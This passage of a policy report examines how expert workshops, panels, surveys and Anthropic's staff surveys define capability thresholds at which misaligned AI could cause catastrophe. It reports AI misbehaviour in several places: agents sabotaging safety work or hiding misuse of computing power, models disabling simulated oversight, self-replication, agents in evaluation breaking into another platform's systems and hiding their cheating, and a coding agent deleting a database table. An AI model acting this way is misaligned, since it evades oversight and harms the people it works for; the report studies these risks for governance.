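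## Thresholds written by groups of experts

Some experts have met and written a joint definition of how capable AI must be before misalignment could cause a catastrophe. Such definitions can be much more exact than those from a survey or an interview, because people have to work out what they mean before they can agree on a text. But readers usually see only the text, so they can't tell how many participants fully agreed with it.

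The most detailed example comes from a two-day workshop on AI systems that do AI research. The Safe AI Forum, which organises international meetings of AI scientists, brought together 20 people from academia, industry, civil society and policymaking. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) presents two thresholds from the workshop, along with four safeguards that AI developers should have in place by the time they reach those thresholds.

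### When AI does most of a lab's research

Threshold One is the point at which AI agents "automate most internal research and engineering". A lab reaches it when not using AI agents in its software research and development would reduce its productivity more than laying off half of its software engineers and researchers. This research and development includes running experiments, security engineering and building infrastructure.

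Take an invented lab with 1,000 engineers and researchers, who complete 500 projects a year with the help of AI agents.

| Situation | Projects a year | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| All staff, with agents | 500 | – |
| All staff, without agents | 200 | 300 |
| Half the staff, with agents | 250 | 250 |

Giving up the agents would cost this lab more than the layoffs, so it has crossed the threshold. If the full staff could complete 300 projects without agents, giving them up would cost only 200, and the lab would still be below it. Both losses start from the same 500 projects, so the comparison reduces to a simpler test:

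output(half the staff, with agents) > output(all staff, without agents)

If output is proportional to the number of staff, a lab passes the threshold once agents make its people more than twice as productive. Under the formula used earlier for Owen's interviews, 1 / (1 − a), this happens when agents instantly do more than half of the work that used to fill people's hours. That is consistent with the word "most" in the threshold.

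Output is rarely proportional to staff, though. After layoffs, each remaining researcher would have more computing power for experiments, and managers would keep the best people and projects. Suppose half the staff, still using the agents, could complete 350 projects, compared with 500 for the full staff. The layoffs would then reduce output by only 150 projects, and agents that raised the full staff's output from 340 to 500 would be enough to cross the threshold, although that is an increase of less than half. Two labs with identical agents could therefore fall on opposite sides of the threshold because one has less computing power per researcher.

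A company would have to estimate both losses, since none will lay off half its researchers to find out. Clymer and colleagues suggest tracking how much code agents write, the length of the tasks they can do, and how helpful technical staff find them. If Anthropic's staff are even roughly right that AI speeds them up about twelvefold, the company is well past Threshold One. Yet in the July 2026 statement mentioned earlier, AI company staff warned only that they "could be close to automating AI research", according to the Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*. The signatories presumably meant something more demanding than doubling researchers' productivity.

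Clymer and colleagues warn that misaligned agents at this level could sabotage safety work or use the company's computers for unapproved purposes. To guard against this, developers should thoroughly understand how they train and test their models, and should be able to detect serious misuse of computing power even when agents try to hide it. The threshold measures how much opportunity agents have to do such things, so a lab could cross it even if all its agents were perfectly obedient.

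### When AI could improve itself to a catastrophic level

Threshold Two is closer to the question of when a catastrophe becomes feasible. AI agents cross it if they can rapidly improve to catastrophic capabilities with little computing power and little human help. The paper gives a figure or description for each of these conditions, and agents must meet all of them.

| Part of the definition | What it means |
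|---|---|
| Rapid improvement | For example, within one year |
| Catastrophic capabilities | Enough to disrupt key government institutions or cause destruction on the scale of tens of millions of deaths |
| Little computing power | Less than 100 times what developers at the frontier are using for training at the time |
| Little human assistance | No more than a handful of people with generic technical skills |

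These figures make the threshold far more specific than "AI that improves itself", but they still leave much room for interpretation. Tens of millions of deaths is a much lower bar than LEAP's tenth of humanity, or more than 800 million people. Disrupting key government institutions could be a lower bar still, since a cyberattack might do it without killing anyone. The limit on computing power is surprisingly high. If leading developers were spending $1 billion on computing power for training, AI that needed $90 billion worth to become catastrophic would still qualify.

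At this level, governments and safety researchers might be unable to keep up, and dangerous systems could be stolen or copy themselves out of the company, then continue improving elsewhere. Clymer and colleagues therefore want developers to tell their governments quickly about new catastrophic risks, and to have security strong enough to stop both well-resourced attackers and the AI itself.

The limits in the definition fit some of these dangers better than others. Thieves would rarely have close to a hundred times a leading developer's computing power, so the limit on computing power looks too loose for the danger of theft. And if a company needed a thousand expert researchers to make the same progress in a year, its government would have just as little time to react, but the company's AI wouldn't meet the definition.

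Clymer and colleagues propose no metric for Threshold Two, because a developer would have to predict whether its AI's improvement would continue or level off. They also accept that AI may never cross it. The researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed had the same difficulty with red lines. Nobody knows how to test for Threshold Two, which describes something plainly dangerous. A lab can at least estimate whether it has crossed Threshold One, though crossing it may not be dangerous.

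### What "general agreement" covers

According to Clymer and colleagues, the workshop ended in "a general agreement" on how the risks could arise, the thresholds and the recommendations. They published no votes, individual probabilities or dissenting statements. The phrase could mean that all 20 participants accepted every figure, or that most liked the draft and nobody objected strongly. The paper has 13 authors, who thank six other people by name but attribute no opinion to any individual.

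Participants may also have agreed more readily because agreeing had few consequences. Clymer and colleagues call the thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action" and say they are nonbinding. A company researcher could accept a threshold as a useful way to talk about risk and still oppose a law based on it.

The words "bare minimum" make agreement easier too. Suppose three people would require safeguards at levels 2, 3 and 4. All three can sign a statement that safeguards must exist by level 4, because the two more worried people can regard this as a minimum. The person who chose level 4 would refuse to sign a statement that named level 2. If a group needs everyone's consent, its least worried member sets the level. The paper doesn't describe how the participants settled their differences, so this may not have happened, but an agreed threshold may differ from the level a typical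 participant would have chosen.

The workshop also did not publish a probability of catastrophe at either threshold or a limit on acceptable risk, both of which the formula given earlier requires. Clymer and colleagues say they are "highly uncertain" whether the rapid improvement in Threshold Two will happen at all, so someone who gave it a 60% chance and someone who gave it a 2% chance could both have signed.

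The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), which presents red lines from discussions in Athens, is more open about how far participants agreed. It states that the specific red lines "do not represent full consensus among participants" and describes them as ideas that gathered notable support, which could mean support from a third of the participants or from nearly all of them.

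### The International Dialogues' red lines

The Beijing workshop's red lines from March 2024 are broader than Clymer and colleagues' thresholds and have had more prominent backers. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together leading scientists from China, North America and Europe. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* describes a two-day meeting that began with technical and governance discussions and ended in a joint statement. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five things that no AI system should do or be able to do:

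- copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance", which includes creating new systems that are at least as capable
- take actions that unduly increase its power and influence
- substantially help people to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions
- carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm
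- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other lines

The list mixes abilities with behaviour. A system crosses the line on copying if it can copy itself without permission, even if it never does, but it crosses the line on power only by acting. A company could enforce a rule about behaviour by closely monitoring a capable model, but to enforce a rule about ability, the company would have to remove the ability or never create it.

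Words such as "unduly", "substantially" and "serious" are also vague, and experts have disagreed about whether AI has crossed even the plainer line on copying. Clymer and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Xudong Pan, Min Yang and others titled *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*. Pan and Yang also helped write the workshop paper. More than a year later, however, Bengio and colleagues wrote that models could not reliably complete key steps of self-replication, such as passing the identity checks needed to rent cloud computing. Copying files to another server in a laboratory is very different from surviving on the internet, and the red line doesn't specify which one counts.

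IDAIS called its list of red lines non-exhaustive and asked for tests that would make the lines usable before there was a meaningful risk of crossing them. It wanted developers to bear the burden of proof. The statement from its later meeting in Venice, published in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, would also have developers show their national authorities that their systems will not cross the Beijing lines. In July 2025, scientists at a meeting in Shanghai again called for red lines, as Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reports. The 2026 London declaration concentrated on cyberattacks and biological misuse. It mentioned loss of control as one of the challenges ahead, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

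Clymer and colleagues wrote their paper partly because the line on self-improvement didn't make clear what counts as meaningful human approval. Their thresholds specify how much AI contributes to research, or how fast it could improve, and leave the question of approval to the recommended safeguards.

A different group later chose more permissive wording in the *Rome Declaration for an Unarmed and Disarming Peace* (2026), which opposes only "fully-automated recursive self-improvement", and only where people lack the means to monitor it and, if necessary, halt it. The declaration would permit a company to approve a project in which AI designs its own successor without human help, as long as staff watch and can switch it off. The Beijing statement, which requires human assistance as well as approval, rules this out. Both texts could still be cited as expert support for a red line on self-improvement.

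### A workshop that published its disagreements

In July 2025, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University held a closed, day-and-a-half workshop on automated AI research. The participants came from AI companies, government, academia and civil society. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes where they agreed and disagreed.

Participants in the second workshop broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion is possible and that people should start preparing for it now. They also shared two general concerns, that people would oversee less of the research and that they would have less time to respond to new capabilities. Toner and colleagues credit both concerns to Clymer and colleagues' paper, so the participants endorsed them but did not arrive at them independently.

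Participants disagreed widely about how likely an intelligence explosion is and how it ranks among the risks from AI. Toner and colleagues found that people kept talking past each other because they had different pictures of how automation would proceed:

- **Explosion:** AI takes over more and more of the research, and the boost to productivity grows from perhaps 20% to tenfold and eventually a thousandfold.
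- **Fizzle:** AI does more and more of the research, but the improvements become too small to drive further ones, and capabilities level off.
- **Amdahl's law:** AI cannot do certain tasks, and these limit the overall pace. The name comes from a principle in computer science about bottlenecks.
- **Expanding pie:** Progress keeps requiring new kinds of work that only people can do.

Two participants could agree on when a lab crossed Threshold One but disagree about whether it mattered, because they have different pictures in mind. If 30% of the work can never be handed to AI, then AI can make research at most 1 / 0.3, or about 3.3, times as fast. A lab could then cross Threshold One comfortably and never come near Threshold Two. In the explosion picture, crossing Threshold One could be an early step towards Threshold Two.

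New evidence may not resolve this disagreement. At the time, leading models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. Someone expecting slow progress could take this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone expecting fast progress could blame the software connecting the model to the computer. Experts also disagreed about whether AI that excels at AI research would be good at much else. If it had to learn other fields through slow trial and error, society would have some time to respond after a company automated its research.

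The workshop set no threshold, but Toner and colleagues name three abilities that high levels of automation would probably require. AI would have to complete tasks that take people several months, handle "messy" tasks with vague goals, and keep learning as it works. They knew of no benchmarks for coming up with research ideas or setting research strategy. Companies might therefore see little evidence of progress on the hardest parts of research until shortly before AI could do all of it.

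The two workshops suggest that groups find it easier to publish either exact definitions or open disagreement than to publish both. Clymer and colleagues gave figures but reported no dissent. Toner and colleagues described the dissent but gave no capability level and did not say how many people held each view. Deliberation was still valuable at the second workshop, because a survey could not have revealed that people were talking past each other. Discussions there also led to a joint article by prominent advocates of the fast and slow views, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

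A group could be both precise and open if its members drafted a definition together and then answered privately. Each member could estimate the chance of catastrophe at the agreed capability level and say where they would have set the threshold. A survey can count support for a threshold this way, but it works best when respondents share a definition, which workshops are good at writing.

### Whether current AI systems fall short

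The *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio chaired, drew on more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. Its list of abilities that loss of control might require includes deception, long-range planning, persuasion and inferring people's beliefs and motives. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems showed early signs of the relevant abilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control.

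They gave several reasons. Agents consistently failed at longer tasks, lost track of their progress and often could not adapt to unexpected obstacles. Models had disabled simulated oversight in laboratories, but they usually failed in basic ways or got caught. Loss of control would also require a system to combine several abilities over a long period in the real world, which the systems of the time could not do.

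Experts who disagree about where a threshold lies can still agree that a system is below it, as long as the system is below every level that any of them finds plausible. Once AI reaches the lowest level that some experts consider dangerous, experts will also disagree about whether existing systems are safe. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to say at what point the risk of models undermining control would justify mandatory safeguards.

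The writing team reports that some experts find human extinction plausible, while others think AI will never develop the necessary abilities or that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour in time, but it doesn't say how many hold each view. The team had full discretion over the text, and a disclaimer says that the text doesn't necessarily represent the views of the chair or any individual contributor. The judgement about current systems therefore can't be read as a vote among 100 experts.

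Later assessments in 2026 only partly revise that judgement. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) still describes capabilities in July as insufficient for a loss of control, though it cites the *International AI Safety Report* for this rather than making a new assessment. It also reports "credible fears in the scientific community" that some AI agents could soon spread through cyberspace like an invasive species, and notes that existing agents have earned cryptocurrency to keep themselves running. It calls for clear red lines that people can put into practice, much as IDAIS had two years earlier.

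A bigger change came in September, after AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), 40 experts on a United Nations panel assess the incident. Bengio, the panel's co-chair, says in it that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together in a real system. These are essentially the three conditions the *International AI Safety Report* had listed in February. The panel found no assurance that people can reliably keep AI agents under control today, whereas the February report had said that current systems "do not pose immediate loss of control risks".

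Part of this difference comes from the definitions. The UN panel defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. The February report also requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible, so an attack that people eventually stopped could meet the panel's definition but not the February report's. The panel doesn't predict a severe loss of control, and it hasn't said that current systems could cause an irreversible one. But the incident undermines the February report's assurance that worrying behaviour had appeared only in rudimentary forms in laboratories. The argument from long tasks is also weaker, since METR's November estimate of the doubling time for time horizons is about half the seven months that Bengio and colleagues had cited.

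Bengio is blunter when he speaks only for himself. In *AI Is at a Turning Point* (2026), he calls the recent incidents a "real-world preview" of losing control of AI. Two weeks later, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, he described "uncontrolled AI agents" that had launched coordinated cyberattacks and hidden their cheating. Events since the cautious February text partly explain the difference, but a chair writing for more than 100 contributors also has less freedom than the author of an opinion piece.

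The same people helped to produce many of these documents, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it might seem. Bengio also co-founded IDAIS with Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, and all four sat on the steering committee for the Singapore document. Russell, Yao and Zhang were senior advisers to the *International AI Safety Report*. Sören Mindermann was a scientific adviser to that report, a lead writer of the Singapore document and a co-author of the paper with the two workshop thresholds.

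## Two large expert panels on risks and thresholds

The workshop that produced Threshold One and Threshold Two had 20 participants, but two other studies put written questions to far more people. In a Delphi study led by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), 272 experts estimated how likely 24 risks from AI are to cause a catastrophe by 2030. In a survey run with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), 166 experts said how companies and governments should set thresholds. Neither group was asked which capability levels a misalignment scenario needs. The Delphi panel's probabilities weren't tied to any capability level, and the survey respondents judged ways of setting thresholds but didn't set one.

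### How the Delphi study worked

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* describes three rounds of questions in September, October and November 2025. The researchers, from MIT and the University of Queensland, emailed people from a database of conference attendees, authors and referrals, and asked participants to nominate colleagues. Of the 826 people they invited in these two ways, 163 (20%) completed the survey. The rest of the panel came through professional networks or a public form where anyone could nominate themselves, and the researchers could not track response rates for these groups.

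To qualify, a person needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial publications on AI risk or governance. Among panellists who named their type of employer, 45% worked at universities and only nine worked at leading AI companies. Panellists rated only the risks they said they knew about; 125 rated misalignment and 120 rated dangerous capabilities. This kept uninformed guesses out of the results, but the researchers acknowledge that people may be especially worried about their own subject. They also think people who volunteer for surveys on AI risk may be more worried than other experts.

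Before the second and third rounds, panellists saw charts of the group's ratings, other people's anonymous comments and summaries of those comments, and could then revise their answers. According to an AI-generated summary for misalignment, some panellists feared sustained cyberattacks by AI agents, while others thought that AI has no goals of its own. One panellist objected to the second view, giving the example of a coding agent that deletes a table from a company's database while working through its own checklist. They argued that the agent has a goal that conflicts with a human one, however that goal arose.

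The researchers give no figure for how far answers moved between rounds, but some comments show people changing their minds. After reading the comments, one panellist concluded that competition between AI developers could lead to very severe harm and revised their ratings for it. Others wrote that they were keeping their earlier ratings. The survey software filled in each person's previous answers, so an unchanged answer could mean that the person had reconsidered it and still agreed, or had left it alone to save time.

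The probabilities for severity of harm are averages, not a consensus. The researchers tested for consensus only in the ratings of who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for addressing it. They report that panellists disagreed sharply about how much probability to give catastrophe, and misalignment and dangerous capabilities were among the risks with more disagreement.

### What counted as a catastrophe

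For each risk, panellists divided 100 points among five levels of harm, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. The scale covered ten areas of harm. The table shows the top two levels for five of those areas.

| Area | Severe | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths and injuries | Up to 1 million deaths | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence |
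| Financial loss | $100 million to $10 billion | $100 billion or more |
| Infrastructure | Several cities without power | Several countries without power |
| Democracy | An authoritarian takeover | Global democratic collapse or permanent authoritarian rule |
| Privacy | A breach affecting more than a million people | A total surveillance state |

The financial criterion is much easier to meet than the one for deaths. One panellist pointed out that if a million software engineers who earned $100,000 a year were out of work for a year, the loss would count as catastrophic, even in a future that was going well overall. Carlsmith's premise about high-impact failures required ten times as much damage. The researchers originally set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot test because some of the risks already cause more damage than that each year. They didn't raise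 the top of the "severe" level to match, so a $50 billion loss doesn't fit any level.

They also concede that the criteria may not be equally bad, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million. This matters because an outcome had to meet only one criterion. According to MIT FutureTech, the research group that led the study, panellists were to use the highest applicable level when several types of harm were possible. Suppose someone sees a 2% chance of catastrophic harm in each of the ten areas. If the ten are independent, the chance of at least one is

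1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%

If the ten harms always occurred together, the chance would be only 2%. The true figure is presumably in between, and few panellists are likely to have done the calculation. But the example shows how many small probabilities of very different events can combine into a high probability of "catastrophe".

### The figures for misalignment and dangerous capabilities

Panellists answered for two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments continue what they already do but add no further measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Under business as usual, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. With pragmatic mitigations, five risks remained above 10%, and all 24 were at 5% or more.

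| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Misalignment | About 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

The researchers report that the figure for misalignment falls by 8 percentage points to 9%, which implies a starting figure of about 17%. For dangerous capabilities, the 95% confidence interval under business as usual is 16.9% to 26.4%.

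The risk called "dangerous capabilities" covers much more than misalignment, although its name sounds closest to a capability threshold. It includes AI that is good at deception, designing weapons, persuasion, hacking, AI development or spreading copies of itself, whether the harm comes from malicious people, misaligned systems or accidents. One panellist included casualties from AI-enhanced drones in the Russia-Ukraine war. The researchers didn't ask how much of the 21.5% came from each source, so the share due to misalignment is unknown.

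The misalignment category is closer to this report's subject, but it also covers many scenarios, because it includes any AI system that acts against ethical standards or human goals. One panellist expected many narrow systems to pursue goals such as profit or user engagement, and their failures to add up to real economic and social damage. Such systems could cause $100 billion in losses without deceiving anyone or resisting shutdown. Another panellist imagined an AI system that runs laboratory experiments and accidentally creates a lethal virus. These catastrophes require very different abilities, but the 17% includes both, along with the classic AI takeover scenario.

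The categories also overlap, so a disaster caused by a misaligned system's hacking could belong under both misalignment and dangerous capabilities. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), the press release for the study, therefore warns against combining the probabilities into one overall figure.

Misalignment is not among the five risks with the highest average severity, although its chance of catastrophe is higher than that of false information (12.8%), which is on the list. Panellists must therefore have also given misalignment more points than false information at the lower levels of harm. They apparently thought misalignment could turn out to be either minor or disastrous, but expected false information to do substantial harm in most cases.

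### Why the probabilities are so high

LEAP's median expert gave only a 1% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2030, even if progress is rapid. The Delphi study's estimate was higher, probably mostly because LEAP counted only events that kill more than a tenth of humanity. LEAP also asked about a smaller event, with a threshold of 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. Its estimate for that event was roughly 16% by 2031, almost the same as the Delphi panel's figure for misalignment. The Delphi panel still looks more pessimistic, because LEAP's figure is not limited to misalignment and requires far fewer deaths. However, the Delphi definition also includes harms to democracy and privacy, which LEAP's leaves out.

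The Delphi study also reports means, which a few very high answers can raise, while LEAP reports medians. Since panellists disagreed most about the extremes, the median for misalignment may well be much lower than 17%.

The answer format may have raised the estimates too. A panellist with no idea what to expect could give each of the five levels 20 points, which would count as a 20% chance of catastrophe. A similar format probably lowered the estimates in the AI Impacts survey, but dividing points among a few boxes can raise estimates when people's true estimates are very small. Even exposure to toxic content was given at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe under pragmatic mitigations, though one panellist wrote that toxic content alone was unlikely to have catastrophic results within five years. The format seems a more likely reason for the 5% than a widespread belief that toxic content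 might soon kill a million people.

### Why the Delphi study doesn't give a capability level

The researchers chose a five-year period because it was short enough for experts to reason from visible trends and long enough to cover emerging risks. The short period makes the panel's answers less useful for finding a capability threshold. Like other unconditional forecasts, they depend on how capable people expected AI to become by 2030 as well as on how dangerous they thought it would be. For example, someone who thought misalignment would become extremely dangerous in 2035 should have given a low answer.

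One panellist did name a level of capability: reliably completing tasks that take a software engineer about 40 to 80 hours. They expected that leading models could do this by 2030, and thought it would enable misaligned agents to carry out sophisticated attacks on critical infrastructure. The lower end matches the 40-hour milestone that a company researcher proposed to Field and colleagues. The comment is useful because it connects a measurable ability to a specific kind of harm. But it is one person's opinion, because the researchers never asked the other 124 people who claimed expertise in misalignment whether they agreed.

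The same panellist thought that pragmatic mitigations would reduce the risk largely by slowing AI progress and forcing companies to adopt basic internal security, so this person expected AI to be less capable in the scenario with mitigations. The fall from 17% to 9% therefore doesn't measure the effect of better safeguards at a fixed level of capability. The researchers deliberately kept the description of mitigations short, and accept that panellists may have imagined different policies. For example, one panellist might have pictured better monitoring of the same models, while another pictured a world where those models don't yet exist.

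MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study's summary for a general audience, argues that most established frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. The paper makes a similar argument and cites American dam safety guidelines. Elsewhere, however, the researchers describe 10% as only a reference level for comparing the risks, and say that small changes to the scale could move a risk across it. They also describe their figures as summaries of belief, whereas dam engineers can draw on records of past failures.

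In terms of the threshold formula, the study gives a tolerance and an overall probability, but no capability level. Someone who accepts both numbers can conclude only that the threshold lies somewhere among the levels AI might reach by 2030, because if the risk averages 17% across those levels, it must be at least 10% at one or more of them. Those levels could range from slightly better coding agents to AI that surpasses people at everything.

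### What the OECD survey asked

Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, asked about thresholds themselves. Jonas Schuett had also co-written the paper on risk thresholds by Koessler and colleagues. In September and October 2024, his team invited 268 members of the OECD's network of AI experts and 111 other AI researchers. Of these 379 people, 166 took part and 116 reached the end. They rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), so an average of 1 means "somewhat agree". These six statements are the most relevant to where a capability threshold should lie:

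| Statement, shortened | Average |
|---|---|
| Limits of current evaluations make it hard to set and check capability thresholds | 1.21 |
| It is unclear which mitigations are adequate at which level of capability | 1.13 |
| A lack of agreed threat models makes it hard to set capability thresholds | 1.06 |
| Threat models should inform capability thresholds | 1.05 |
| Studies of how much AI improves human performance should inform capability thresholds | 0.61 |
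| Capability thresholds should be based on risk thresholds | 0.54 |

A threat model describes how various factors could plausibly lead to harm. Respondents agreed that capability thresholds should be based on threat models, and agreed just as strongly that the field has not settled on threat models for many risks. This is a particular problem for misalignment, because Clarke and colleagues found that the specialists they surveyed disagreed about how an AI catastrophe would most likely happen.

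The alternatives don't help much. Studies of how much AI improves human performance suit misuse, where researchers can compare people with and without access to a model. If a model acts against its users, researchers have no person whose performance they could measure. Koessler and colleagues recommend basing capability thresholds on risk thresholds, but this procedure had only mild support. Respondents also agreed, with an average of 1.23, that a lack of reliable methods for estimating risk makes risk thresholds hard to set and check.

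Respondents agreed more on what should happen after AI crosses a red line than on how to set one. The statement that companies should pause development and deployment when AI crosses a red line averaged 1.27. None of the 98 statements named a specific capability as a red line or threshold. The statement most closely related to misalignment was that thresholds should depend more on a model's inclinations as AI becomes more capable, but it didn't specify which inclinations or how capable the AI would have to be.

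### Where company respondents differed

Private-sector respondents agreed that the limits of evaluations are a problem, but less strongly than everyone else (an average of 0.667 against 1.455). On average, they slightly opposed basing capability thresholds on risk thresholds (−0.083), while the other respondents supported it (0.697). They also gave much less support to telling an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold (0.5 against 1.333).

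Company staff may trust evaluations more because they know them better, or because their employers' safety policies depend on them. The survey can't separate these explanations. The "private sector" group is also broad. Respondents who agreed to be named include people from Google, Microsoft and the consultancy PwC, so the group's averages aren't the views of leading AI developers.

The split may reflect the answers of very few people. All five private-sector averages that Schuett and colleagues report in this comparison are multiples of 1/12, and all five for the other respondents are multiples of 1/33. Groups of 12 and 33 people would produce such averages, although multiples of those numbers would fit too. The confidence interval for the difference on evaluations runs from 0.29 to 1.28 points, so the difference is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. The researchers also selected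 the largest differences from 98 statements, and differences chosen this way tend to be exaggerated.

### A survey that took thresholds for granted

The survey had no question about whether thresholds are a good way to manage AI risks, or which problems they suit. Schuett and colleagues warn that it may have implied that thresholds are desirable. Its questions about capabilities and computing power may also have suggested that thresholds should focus on those properties of a model. Four participants thought the fixed answers restricted people who disagreed with the survey's assumptions. Respondents could add comments, and 45 people took part in a separate public consultation with open-ended questions, which partly made up for this.

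Agreeing with a statement about thresholds doesn't necessarily mean supporting their use. Someone who thinks capability thresholds are a mistake can still agree that, if companies must use them, they should start from threat models. The same person would readily agree that evaluations are too limited and threat models too disputed. A strong supporter of thresholds who wants more research could give the same answers.

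A few respondents also objected that the survey seemed to assume that more capable AI is always riskier. Gillian Hadfield's scenario of institutional collapse is one possible exception. People who think greater capability can reduce the danger may doubt that any single level separates safe systems from dangerous ones. To record that doubt, a survey would need to let them answer that no such level exists.

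## Staff surveys on whether a model has crossed a threshold

A company with a threshold in its safety policy has to decide whether each new model has reached it. To do this, Anthropic has relied partly on surveys of its own technical staff. Its May 2025 report on Claude Opus 4 already had a section called "Internal model use survey", and the surveys became more important as models began to pass the company's automated tests. Between November 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic described three such surveys in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models.

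### Why Anthropic asks its staff

Until early 2026, Anthropic's main threshold for automated research was AI R&D-4. According to its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, a model crossed this threshold if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher" at the company. Anthropic then had to produce the written case on misalignment risks mentioned earlier and meet a security standard that it already applied to Opus 4.5. A higher threshold, AI R&D-5, covered AI that dramatically accelerates progress. Anthropic treats skill at AI research as an early warning of broader autonomy, which would make misaligned AI more dangerous.

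Anthropic used to give models research tasks that any model at the threshold should be able to do, and concluded that a model was below the threshold if it failed. By late 2025 these tasks were too easy to rule models out. On one set of tasks, a score below 0.6 would have ruled a model out, and Opus 4.5 scored 0.604. In another test, Opus 4.6 made a piece of code run 427 times as fast. Anthropic estimated that a person would need about 40 hours to achieve even a 300-fold speed-up.

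These tasks are short and well defined, unlike much of a researcher's job. Anthropic expected models to solve all of them soon but still struggle to work alone for weeks or collaborate with colleagues. It argued that measuring a model's effect on real work inside the company could be cheaper and more accurate than building a representative set of tasks, and noted that it already relied on expert judgement for other risks.

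### Three surveys

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes the second survey, and the card for Claude Mythos Preview reports the third. "Scaffolding" is the software around a model that gives it tools and memory. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent.

| | Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Mythos Preview, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 18 | 16 | 18 |
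| Selection | Mostly from the 30 heaviest users of Claude Code | Included people from general research channels and infrastructure roles | Not stated |
| Question | Can it completely automate a junior machine-learning researcher? | Is there more than a 50% chance that three months of better scaffolding and tools could make it a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher? | Is it a drop-in replacement for an entry-level research scientist or engineer, now or after three months' work on scaffolding? |
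| First answers | None thought it crossed the threshold; two called it a near-complete replacement, with caveats | 11 unlikely, 3 likely, 2 already possible | 1 already a replacement; 4 gave a 50% chance |
| Productivity gain | Median 100%, mean 220% | Median 100%, mean 152%, range 30% to 700% | About fourfold (geometric mean) |

A gain of 100% means twice the output. Anthropic doesn't say whether the fourfold estimate for Mythos Preview came from the same 18 people.

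The mean gain fell between the first two surveys even though Opus 4.6 was the better model. Anthropic attributes the lower figures to no longer concentrating on heavy users, whose work may be unusually easy to automate. It also recognized that other staff may not know a model well enough to judge it. In the first survey, each participant had spent more than two hours deliberately testing Opus 4.5 on their own research tasks. In a separate survey published by Anthropic, staff reported a productivity boost of only 50%, though that survey may have concerned earlier models.

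Only the first survey had a rule fixed in advance. Anthropic would conclude from it that Opus 4.5 had not crossed the threshold if fewer than half of the participants thought the model could replace a junior researcher and the median productivity estimate was below threefold. Anthropic could therefore still have reached that conclusion if eight of the 18 participants had said the model could do the job. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic said only that it would expect many positive answers about a model at the threshold from staff across most or all of the company's research areas.

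### Five answers that changed

In the second survey, five of the 16 respondents initially said that Opus 4.6 could already replace an entry-level researcher or probably could within three months. Several of them had given other answers that seemed to conflict with this, such as that the model was unlikely to manage week-long tasks even with human help, or that they got very little benefit from using it. Anthropic contacted all five and reports that each had either been judging an easier or different threshold, or was more pessimistic on reflection. The system card then gave the result as 0 of 16.

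"Replace an entry-level researcher" can mean doing the tasks that make up the job, or holding the job. Opus 4.6 sometimes finished a week of entry-level work in less than a day with some human guidance, so someone who reads the question as being about tasks could reasonably say yes. But staff reported that it lost track of large codebases, struggled to revise its plans and didn't understand the organisation's priorities. Anthropic says its threshold requires robust competence over long periods, and that doing most of a junior researcher's short tasks is not enough. The gap between tasks and occupations in the AI Impacts surveys may have a similar cause.

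The follow-up may well have corrected misunderstandings, but it could only lower the count, because Anthropic contacted only the people who had given the more worrying answers. If any of the other 11 had imagined a threshold that was harder to meet than the real one, the follow-up would not have revealed the mistake.

Anthropic did not hold such conversations after the Mythos Preview survey, though it suspected they would have lowered the numbers again. The final results rose from none of 16 respondents to five of 18, but the first answers hardly changed, at 31% and 28%. Anthropic nevertheless considered Mythos Preview a large advance. With so few respondents, the surveys could easily miss a real change in opinion. Staff may also expect more of a junior researcher as AI takes over the simpler parts of the work.

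### What an outside reviewer found

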